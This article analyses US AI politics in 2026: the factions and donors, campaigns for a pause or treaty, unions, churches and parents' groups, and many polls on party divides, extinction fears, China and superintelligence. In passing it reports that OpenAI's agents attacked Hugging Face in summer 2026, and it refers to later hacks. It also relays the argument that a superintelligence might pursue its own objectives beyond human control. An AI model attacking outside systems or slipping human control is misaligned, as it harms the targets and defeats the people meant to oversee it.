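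Some investors treat regulation itself as the danger. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) names Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the main donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants one federal law to replace state rules. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, said in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) that Americans must avoid populist distractions while they compete with China. He blamed the effective altruism movement for some of the opposition. Days later the super PAC's non-profit arm ran advertisements saying that Congress should protect children, jobs and intellectual property through standards that let American companies win. The donors would probably lose money if lawmakers slowed AI down, and the advertisements apparently mentioned these worries because they were popular.

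Brockman's donations also complicate OpenAI's position. Sam Altman, who runs the company, agreed with Dario Amodei in September that developers should control the pace at which they advance the most capable AI, while Brockman's money supports candidates who oppose most restrictions on developers.

Other defenders of fast development make the case in moral terms. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, has claimed that strict AI regulation will help usher in the Antichrist, according to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, compares AI's critics with oil companies that spread fear of nuclear power. It argues that exaggerated fears held reactors back, and that people died early from air pollution as a result. Excessive caution can kill,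 but engineers can estimate the risks of reactors from decades of operating them, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

### Groups that want a pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute has changed how it talks to the public. In 2023 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argued in *Close the gates to an inhuman future* that people should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. By 2026 the institute was paying for an $8 million advertising campaign called Protect What's Human (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). The institute also published a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the campaign group Ekō promotes to a mass audience.

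Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition page for the declaration, casts "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" as the villains, although Musk was an early donor to the institute. Its complaints include spying, addicted children, media full of slop, and higher energy and healthcare bills. Ekō wants controllable tools that help people instead of replacing them. These concerns give a worried parent or an underpaid nurse a reason to sign even if they don't believe that AI might kill everyone.

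PauseAI keeps closer to the original fear. Hundreds of people joined its British branch for a march through London in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. One protester, Chris, wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems until people could do it safely. He distinguished this from worries about cybersecurity, which he also thought were important. Marchers like him have no obvious financial interest in a pause, so critics cannot easily call their warnings marketing. ControlAI, founded in London, focuses more on lobbying legislators. In 2024 it proposed that governments ban superintelligence for 20 years.

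Stop the AI Race wants a treaty between the United States and China. About 150 of its supporters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in November, days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. A former software engineer in the crowd blamed the competition more than any one company or country, saying that if Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI would take the lead, and if America slowed down alone, China would.

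The slogans at these protests don't always match. Africanews' *Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes demonstrators outside Anthropic's offices chanting "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), while some carried signs that read "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Taken literally, the chant means that superintelligence is acceptable if it is built slowly, but a ban on recursive self-improvement would make it harder to build at any speed.

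The case for a ban can also appeal to people who care mostly about national security. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* points out that states plan their defence on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. A superintelligence could pursue its own objectives, so a state could lose control of it without any enemy action. A military hawk could accept this argument without caring about electricity bills or billionaires.

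### Irreplaceable copies the nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable tries to combine nearly all of these complaints in one campaign. In the first week of December 2026, it began spending a seven-figure sum to promote a halt to all frontier AI development, the Associated Press reported. It had already called a national walkout for 20 October, which it advertised on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

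On its website, the group Irreplaceable promises Americans "a say" in how AI gets used, "a stake" in the economy it creates, and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that threaten human existence. It blames a handful of rich executives for the lack of all three. Only the slowdown is directly about superintelligence. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, who earlier co-founded the climate campaign 350.org, thinks a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

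His model is the campaign that Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, began in 1980 with a four-page proposal. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026), activists put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts districts, and 59 per cent of voters supported it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York. The supporters included retired admirals, trade unions, Hollywood celebrities and people who simply wanted a balanced budget. A historian of the movement called the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone".

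Forsberg thought the public would like her plan because it was simple and applied to both superpowers. Irreplaceable's demand is equally simple, but its lawsuit would bind only five American companies. Stop the AI Race is closer to Forsberg on who should be bound. The difference matters because conservatives in the 1980s feared that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. America leads in frontier AI, so a mutual freeze might preserve its lead, but a freeze on American companies alone would give it up.

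Irreplaceable's coalition is also less varied. None of its 18 partners for the walkout is plainly conservative, and they include the Women's March, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change. Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, a platform for Democrats and progressive causes. The lawsuit brought in one exception, Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI.

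Irreplaceable's walkout page says that after the 1982 rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", which leaves out a lot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, and Reagan won 49 states the next year. He signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987, but historians still argue about how much credit the protesters deserve. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, revives the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". If Aroneanu's campaign goes the same way, it could change what politicians feel obliged to say about AI without winning a freeze.

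Yudkowsky and Soares's institute prefers a different nuclear precedent, and in May it proposed an agreement modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, objects that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty, and that American protection did more than the treaty to discourage the rest. But three of the four, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined. Their bombs show that a treaty cannot bind countries that stay outside it, but are little evidence of whether members cheat. Countries that stayed out would probably be a worse problem with superintelligence, since one project might be enough to endanger everyone.

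### Researchers who start with present harms

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, helped organise a People's AI Action Plan in response to Trump's July 2025 plan. It lists consumer, disability and environmental groups among its allies, along with the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. They see the central problem as the power that AI companies already have over workers, customers and governments, and they want public authorities to restrain it now.

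The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the revival of nuclear power serves almost exclusively AI companies' demand for electricity, and that people are using "the pretense of an AI arms race with China" to discard safety standards. Supporters of a pause might welcome that criticism of racing. But the institute also doubts that AI systems work as well as their makers claim, and readers who share that doubt have less reason to fear that AI will soon surpass human intelligence.

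The two movements still compete for money and attention. Catherine Bracy, an advocate on the left, writes in *The Critics are Right* that her side has less funding than AI safety groups, "who seem to save their harshest critiques for us". She admits that the left has failed to turn policy work into a story that moves ordinary people. Some organisations work with both sides, though. Ekō, for example, joined AI Now's coalition and also collects signatures for the Future of Life Institute's declaration.

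### Jobs, dignity and children

Unions mostly describe AI as a question of who decides what happens at work. They blame employers who cut jobs, monitor staff or copy their work without consent, and they want the right to bargain over how employers use AI. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from forcing them to use AI. Unions have an interest in such rules because employers then need their agreement.

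The American Federation of Teachers wants to restrain the AI industry's political influence, but it does not oppose the technology. Gage lists it among the backers of Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that wants to make AI industry money a liability for those who take it. Yet in 2025 the union itself accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. It can reasonably want both influence over the companies and help from them. National Nurses United went further by backing the walkout for a freeze. Unions do have reason to worry about superintelligence, because workers whose labour nobody needs have no bargaining power, and a contract with an employer cannot prevent that.

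Pope Leo XIV has linked AI to labour since the start of his papacy. In May 2025 he said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor". He warned about AI's risks again a year later in his first encyclical, a formal letter on doctrine. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and warned that AI and nuclear weapons together were eroding human control over decisions about survival. They urged governments to halt both arms races and asked the public to mobilise.

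The Church blames a habit of valuing people for their usefulness at least as much as it blames particular companies. Its main remedy is to keep people responsible for moral decisions. It also has institutional interests, since it runs schools and hospitals that will use AI and wants its teaching to influence politics.

Many evangelicals base their view of AI on the belief that God made humans in his image. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, resolved in 2023 that human dignity should be central to any rules on AI. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, the two evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump in 2025, applied a similar idea to autonomous machines smarter than people. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity, because they think it wrong to make a rival to humanity, would still object if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence.

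Parents' groups usually focus first on products their children already use. Several families have sued AI companies over teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These groups blame companies that put growth before safety, and tend to ask for age limits, safer design and the right to sue. Brooke Istook, who leads Heat Initiative, says she joined the lawsuit because uncontrollable AI would make "the protections we've spent years fighting for" inadequate. Her argument extends the campaign from chatbots to frontier development, which not every parent who supports limits on chatbots will accept.

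Some conservatives combine several of these concerns. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump should listen to child-safety groups, religious Americans and workers, and blamed David Sacks's influence for the administration's unpopular policy. But the conservative critics described in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* mostly propose limiting minors' use of chatbots or limiting data centres. Their ideas about jobs are vaguer, because government help for displaced workers is an awkward subject for Republicans.

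### Neighbours of data centres, and their famous allies

Residents who oppose a data centre usually complain about electricity bills, noise and the water used for cooling. They blame the company, the utility and the officials who approved it. Most would be satisfied if the developer withdrew or, in some cases, paid the full cost. They have a clear interest because they live near the data centre, while its customers may be anywhere.

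Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) found in *As the US Midterms Approach* that progressives and Trump supporters were turning out against data centres in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina, Michigan and elsewhere. The industry has responded through Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash when it announced advertisements defending data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

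Some residents oppose data centers because of noise or because they fear for their wells. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon side with them, mainly for other reasons, and opponents of a data center need not agree on anything else. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez say their moratorium would stop a race to eliminate "hundreds of millions of jobs" or to build an AI that destroys the planet. Bannon fears that companies are trying to build machines that surpass people.

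An alliance between Sanders and Bannon can probably stop a subsidy or a permit, but the two seem unlikely to support the same licensing agency. Sanders wants a new federal department and negotiations with Beijing. Bannon promised in 2017 to bring about the "deconstruction of the administrative state" and has long wanted to cut China off from American technology.

Similar alliances are forming elsewhere. Greg Casar has looked for common ground with libertarians on surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Humans First, a group described in the same article, says it speaks for Trump's base on AI, but sources familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had influence at the White House. Both claims could be true, since a group can share the views of many Republican voters without having access to the president.

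### Do six factions cover all this?

Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people in this debate into six factions. The Tech Right wants fast development, while AI Safety wants binding rules for frontier laboratories. AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. AI Ethics corresponds roughly to the researchers who focus on present harms. MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust the industry, and Pragmatists shape the text of bills.

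The scheme works best for donors, whose contributions leave public records. It works less well for OpenAI, whose president funds the Tech Right while some of its researchers call for a slowdown. Irreplaceable uses language like that of the AI Populists but demands a freeze because the technology itself might kill people. Churches and parents' groups do not clearly fit any category, although they offer reasons that neither party can easily dismiss. The categories are also inconsistent, since some describe organised donors and others describe voters or people who draft laws.

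A different method produces different groups. For *AI discourse analyzed*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, researchers collected about 400,000 posts from some 740 prominent Twitter accounts, had an AI system summarise each account's views, and grouped the summaries. They found five camps:

- a "Pragmatic Safety Establishment", which thinks good institutions and technical safeguards can make AGI safe;
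- people who think AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe;
- people who want the most capable systems as soon as possible;
- supporters of openly published models;
- sceptics of the current approach to AI.

The five camps usefully divide Gage's AI Safety faction, because someone who trusts good institutions may accept audits while someone who expects catastrophe wants a ban. But they leave out unions, churches and angry neighbours, who were unlikely to appear in a sample of accounts that AI specialists follow. Gage's scheme is better for understanding campaigns, and the five camps are better for understanding arguments among specialists.

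Gage also takes part in the politics she describes. Her institute is the non-profit sister of Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for progressives, and her guide has an extra section on the AI Populists, the faction closest to Democratic donors. That doesn't make her wrong, and she warns readers that it is hard to tell how much of the populists' success against the candidates they targeted was due to a good year for Democrats. But a clear division between safety donors and populists is more useful to Democrats choosing allies than to the two groups themselves, whose members sometimes sign the same petitions and join the same lawsuits.

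### When a bill has to choose

Groups can unite to oppose something even when their reasons differ. Once there is a bill, each group can compare it with what it wanted. The table shows how far three possible bills would satisfy each group, judging by its current demands.

| Group | Pause on frontier models | Liability for harm | Child-protection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and ban campaigners | Their main demand | Useful for smaller disasters, too late for extinction | Almost no effect on their main worry |
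| Present-harms researchers | Leaves existing systems in use | Helps, if victims can prove the harm | Helps one group of victims |
| Unions | Might delay job losses | Little help with lawful layoffs | Little help |
| Parents' groups | Leaves today's chatbots in use | A common demand | Their main demand |
| Data-centre residents | Might reduce new construction | Helps only with damage they can prove | No help |

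Child-protection rules are the easiest of the three for companies and Republican leaders to accept, so they are the most likely to divide the coalition. If Congress paired strict rules on chatbots for minors with a ban on state regulation of frontier development, many parents' groups might take the deal after years of failed bills. Campaigners for a pause would then lose both the state laws and some of their most sympathetic allies.

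The compromise that Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted in 2025 exempted children's safety laws from preemption, as did the White House framework of March 2026. Some Democrats are also interested in preemption. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said she was working on a bill to override a broad range of state AI laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements against her. The campaign highlighted risks to children and civil rights, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. If Trahan exempted laws on both, the group would need a new argument, even if her bill still removed every state rule on frontier models.

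Liability might hold more of the coalition together. Parents want it, researchers who focus on AI's present harms can use it, and JD Vance has spoken in favour of holding companies accountable. But it doesn't help people who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, because no one would be left to sue. A bill could combine all three remedies, as Irreplaceable combines its three promises, but legislators who need votes can drop the slowdown and keep the popular parts.

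### Does the wording matter?

In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, ran two advertisements in Washington with different messages for different audiences, according to QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). One showed the Republican senator Ted Cruz asking Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity.

Public opinion of technology companies also seems to depend on what they are called. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, cites November 2025 polling by David Shor, a Democratic analyst. The seven largest technology companies had an average net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable opinions) of +34 points, while "Big Tech" scored −2. The figures come from a report by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that wants Democrats to attack the industry less, and they predate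 the hacks of 2026. They suggest why campaigners attack "Big Tech" and companies prefer to be known by their own names. But people may have been thinking of different things, such as a parcel when asked about Amazon and a monopoly when asked about "Big Tech".

In a 2025 study, Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction did not distract people from present harms. They randomly assigned participants to see news headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits, to separate the headlines' effect from opinions people already held. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The finding is encouraging for a group like Irreplaceable that wants to talk about both.

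The study compared kinds of headline rather than appeals to each party, so Steinhauser can't use it to learn whether Republicans respond better to killer robots or to threats against their children. He can't learn this from his two advertisements either, because he chose who would see which. To find out, he would have to show both advertisements at random to Republicans and Democrats, then ask everyone the same question about what Congress should do.

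## What do voters think, and how far apart are the parties' supporters?

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, asks Americans every year whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

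| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | 14, Republicans more concerned |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | 14, Republicans more concerned |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | 13, Republicans more concerned |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | 9, Republicans more concerned |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 1, effectively level |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | 7, Democrats more concerned |

The divide between the parties' supporters closed in 2025, then reopened with their positions reversed. The national figure has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since 2023 because the changes among each party's supporters cancelled each other out.

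The reversal came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in summer 2026 and before Trump wrote his "HOAX" posts that September. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ran from 22 to 28 June, about two weeks before the attack (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The biggest swing between two surveys, ten points, came between August 2024 and June 2025, when Trump was elected and returned to office. That would fit voters taking their cue from a president they like or dislike, though the divide had already narrowed a little the year before.

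Among liberal Democrats, concern rose from 45 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2026, while among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. It hardly changed among moderates in either party. Age may also explain some of the shift, since younger adults are more likely to be Democrats. McClain and Park show that since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

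Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats told Pew Research Center that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats said so.

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI moved even further. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 per cent. Between the two surveys, a Republican administration replaced a Democratic one. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that by March 2025 Democrats trusted the European Union to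 regulate AI more than they trusted the United States.

Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies have diverged, which a change of president cannot so easily explain. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53 per cent among Republicans and risen to 65 per cent among Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) describes the same divergence in the Axios Harris survey of company reputations.

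However, the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). This was the largest fall of any political group, although Republicans remained the most trusting. In the same survey series, which Gallup has run with Bentley University since 2023, the share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Responses to Pew's question show no such dip, perhaps because people can worry about AI's future while thinking it has done little harm so far.

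### How many people expect extinction?

Neither of those long-running questions mentions superintelligence or human extinction, and someone could answer both with a customer-service chatbot in mind. By autumn 2026 pollsters were asking about extinction directly. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. According to ABC's report, reprinted by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. The share was 40 per cent among Democrats, 34 per cent among independents and 24 per cent among Republicans. Overall, more than twice as many people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers as saw a high risk of extinction.

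Other pollsters have found far more people worried about extinction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll, published in mid-September, in which 63 per cent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov ran that survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants cautious AI development.

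The polls asked different questions, so these figures do not show that belief in extinction halved within three years. A person who puts the chance at 5 per cent could agree that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity and that there is a "real possibility" of it, but still not call the risk high. The ABC poll probably comes closest to measuring how many people are seriously alarmed, while the Politico and YouGov polls are better measures of how many do not rule extinction out.

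The wording also affects the party divide, which was about zero on the 2023 question and 16 points in October 2026. Some of that difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since Democrats became more concerned and Republicans less so on Pew's unchanged question over the same period. The 16-point figure is also uncertain. ABC put several questions to only half its sample. If the extinction question was one of them, and each party made up about 30 per cent of the people asked, sampling error alone would allow a true divide of roughly 9 to 23 points.

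### Where is the divide widest?

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, finishing the day before Trump's meeting with AI executives. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose that answer, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. The panel is a random sample, and the overall margin of error is 2.9 percentage points.

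About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both goals, and on promoting innovation. They disagreed much more about limiting environmental harm, which more Democrats considered important, and about competing with countries such as China, which more Republicans considered important.

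Three other surveys help to fill in the picture:

- For *The Economist*, YouGov asked on 18–21 September how serious AI's risks were. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives "very serious" as the answer of 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans.
- In Georgia, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) had the state university telephone 1,000 likely voters on 7–15 October. Most in both parties wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.
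- The AI Policy Institute asked in June about a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports majorities for it in both parties.

In the table, the questions run from the smallest party divide to the largest.

| Opinion | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Divide (points) | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control is highly important | About the same | About the same | Small | AP-NORC |
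| AI will mean fewer jobs | 75 | 68 | 7 | Pew |
| Government should review advanced models before release | 76 | 64 | 12 | AI Policy Institute |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68 | 55 | 13 | ABC/Post/Ipsos |
| High risk of human extinction | 40 | 24 | 16 | ABC/Post/Ipsos |
| Government, not just companies, should do more to regulate AI | 82 | 61 | 21 | Georgia voters |
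| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 | AP-NORC |
| Oppose a new data centre in their community | 81 | 58 | 23 | ABC/Post/Ipsos |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 | YouGov |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80 | 54 | 26 | ABC/Post/Ipsos |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66 | 36 | 30 | ABC/Post/Ipsos |

Small differences in the ranking mean little, because the pollsters count party supporters differently. ABC and YouGov report independents separately, so their party figures cover mostly committed supporters and tend to show a wider gap than Pew's, which include independents who lean towards a party.

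Supporters of the two parties agree most that humans should control AI, which hardly anybody opposes. JD Vance supports fast development but also says that man must control the robots, so a Republican can want AI kept under human control and still trust companies to manage it. The 80 per cent who want human control should therefore not all be counted as supporters of a pause, let alone a ban.

The divide grows when a question touches on issues the parties have fought over for decades, such as inequality and the environment, probably because many people apply their existing views to a new technology. Others may be answering based on their opinion of the president, since a Republican who says the government isn't doing enough is criticising Trump's administration. In the ABC poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, against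 49 per cent of other Republicans. That 31-point gap is wider than any gap between the parties in the table.

It also matters whether a divide puts most of the two parties' supporters on opposite sides. The parties differ by 22 points on the pace of AI, yet most people in each think development is too fast. A Republican politician who proposes slowing down has 54 per cent of the party's supporters on his side, though another sample might have put the figure just under half. On inequality, most Democrats see a high risk and most Republicans do not.

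Demand for regulation was already high before the summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey from February and March 2026 in which 65 per cent said the government had done too little, including majorities of both parties and of independents. In October, after the attacks and the warnings that followed, about 66 per cent told ABC that it was not doing enough. The two polls worded their questions differently, so comparing them could miss a modest change, but a large increase in support for regulation should have shown up.

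### What happens when the question includes China?

Defenders of fast development say voters would think differently if they considered the consequences of falling behind China. Polls partly support this claim, but how much depends on how clearly the question states those consequences.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development, to manage potential risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten, including majorities of both parties, chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But they could do so without accepting that America might lose its lead. In its poll, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Respondents were split, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead.

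The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, worded its June 2024 poll more favourably to caution than Fox did. It asked people to choose between moving as fast as possible and a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 75 per cent of each party's supporters preferred the careful approach. Describing that approach as a defence against America's enemies would appeal to most Republicans who worry about China.

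Change Research, a polling firm with mostly progressive clients, ran a fairer test because its questions stated the possible downside of regulation. In March 2025, majorities in both parties wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. In April 2026, the firm asked about stricter rules that might give China the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters still wanted the rules, and that more Republicans supported them than opposed them. That is a weaker claim about Republicans than the majority reported in 2025. Their support may have slipped, or they may have reacted to the mention of China.

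Republicans care more than Democrats about America leading the world in AI, and differing views about who is ahead do not seem to explain why. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats say American leadership is extremely or very important. Yet Democrats are more likely to think China is already ahead, at 43 per cent compared with 30 per cent of Republicans. Age divides people even more than party does, with 56 per cent of those over 64 considering American leadership highly important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

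Survey questions that make people choose between two aims also miss the many who want both. Gallup found that Americans favoured advancing AI at home while keeping rules for safety and data security. Gallup did the research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which was set up to strengthen America against rivals in technology, so a slanted questionnaire is unlikely to explain the support for safety rules.

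Conjoint experiments, in which people choose between whole packages of policy, are a better way to study such trade-offs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe one they ran in December 2025. They showed 14,239 adults in seven countries, 2,012 of them American, pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

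Putting safety first mattered most. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that favoured safety about 56 per cent of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference for safety, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If the aims were assigned independently and at random, roughly 62 per cent chose safety in the pairs where the aims differed. That is a clear majority, but well below Fox's eight in ten. People were also weighing two other features, as they would with a real bill.

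Americans preferred safety to innovation, and government control to company control. They had no clear preference between national and international rules. People in five of the other six countries favoured international rules. Campaigners for a treaty with China therefore can't point to strong public demand in the US, but they don't face strong public resistance there either.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people liked. Whether people saw AI as risky or unpredictable mattered more. American polls do show party divides, but the researchers measured ideology rather than party and combined all seven countries, so the findings may not conflict. The researchers also asked about AI at work, in policing and in war, so their results are better evidence of how people think about regulation in general than of how they would vote on superintelligence.

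### Do voters oppose superintelligence itself?

Two polls have covered superintelligence, by name or by close description. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, around the time it released the Statement on Superintelligence. It reported that 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable.

The institute campaigns for a prohibition. Its figure combines supporters of a conditional ban, like the one in its statement, with supporters of a permanent ban, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. The question also leaves out the possible downsides of waiting for proof of safety, which makes waiting hard to oppose.

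Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent of respondents opposed companies building it, and that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

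That definition is close to the one specialists use, which makes the poll more relevant than questions about "AI". But the question is about companies, and some of the 58 per cent might accept the same machine from a government laboratory. People can also oppose a project without supporting a law against it. The pollsters did not ask whether engineers should go to prison for building superintelligence, or whether America should stop if China did not. Judging by the Politico poll, adding the condition about China would probably reduce the majority and might eliminate it.

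Both headline figures combine supporters of all parties. The closest evidence of a party divide comes from the questions on extinction and the pace of development, where Democrats were 16 and 22 points more worried than Republicans. More Democrats than Republicans would probably oppose superintelligence, but the gap could be narrower or wider than on those questions. When the AI Policy Institute asked about guardrails in general, the gap was only five points, with 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans in favour (Cawley, 2026, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*).

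### Does either party own the issue?

On 22 September 2026 Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* said that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI. Rasmussen's results often favour Republicans more than other pollsters' do, so a bias towards Democrats is unlikely to explain the finding. Yet within a week an AP-NORC poll found the parties almost level, with 23 per cent trusting the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21 per cent trusting the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusting neither to do a good job.

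Both results could be accurate. Rasmussen surveyed 1,074 likely voters, while AP-NORC surveyed adults in general, including many who don't vote. In a year when Democrats were more eager to vote, they would make up a larger share of a sample of likely voters than of a sample of all adults.

The answer options may matter even more. If AP-NORC had not let people answer "neither", and the 39 per cent who chose it had split 60 to 40 in favour of the Democrats, the Democrats would have led by about 46 per cent to 37 without anybody changing their mind. If Rasmussen pressed people to name a party, that alone could account for much of the disagreement. After two years of a president they dislike, many people who distrust both parties would pick the opposition if they had to choose.

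Other pollsters mostly agree with AP-NORC that neither party is clearly more trusted on the issue, though the Democrats may have gained. Navigator Research, a polling project with Democratic ties, found that 25 per cent trusted Republicans more and 23 per cent trusted Democrats more. In the ABC poll, the parties were roughly level in April 2026, but the Democrats led by 26 per cent to 19 in October. That lead is larger than chance would normally produce in a sample of that size. But 49 per cent trusted neither party, the same share as in April.

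Even if the Democrats' lead on AI is real, it may reflect their general popularity, since a popular party tends to lead on most issues. Around the time of its AI survey, Rasmussen also had Democrats ahead on national security, usually a strong issue for Republicans, and eight points ahead in its midterm forecast. To show that AI is a particular strength for Democrats, a pollster would have to find them further ahead on it than on other issues. Their seven-point lead on AI was slightly smaller than their lead in the midterm forecast.

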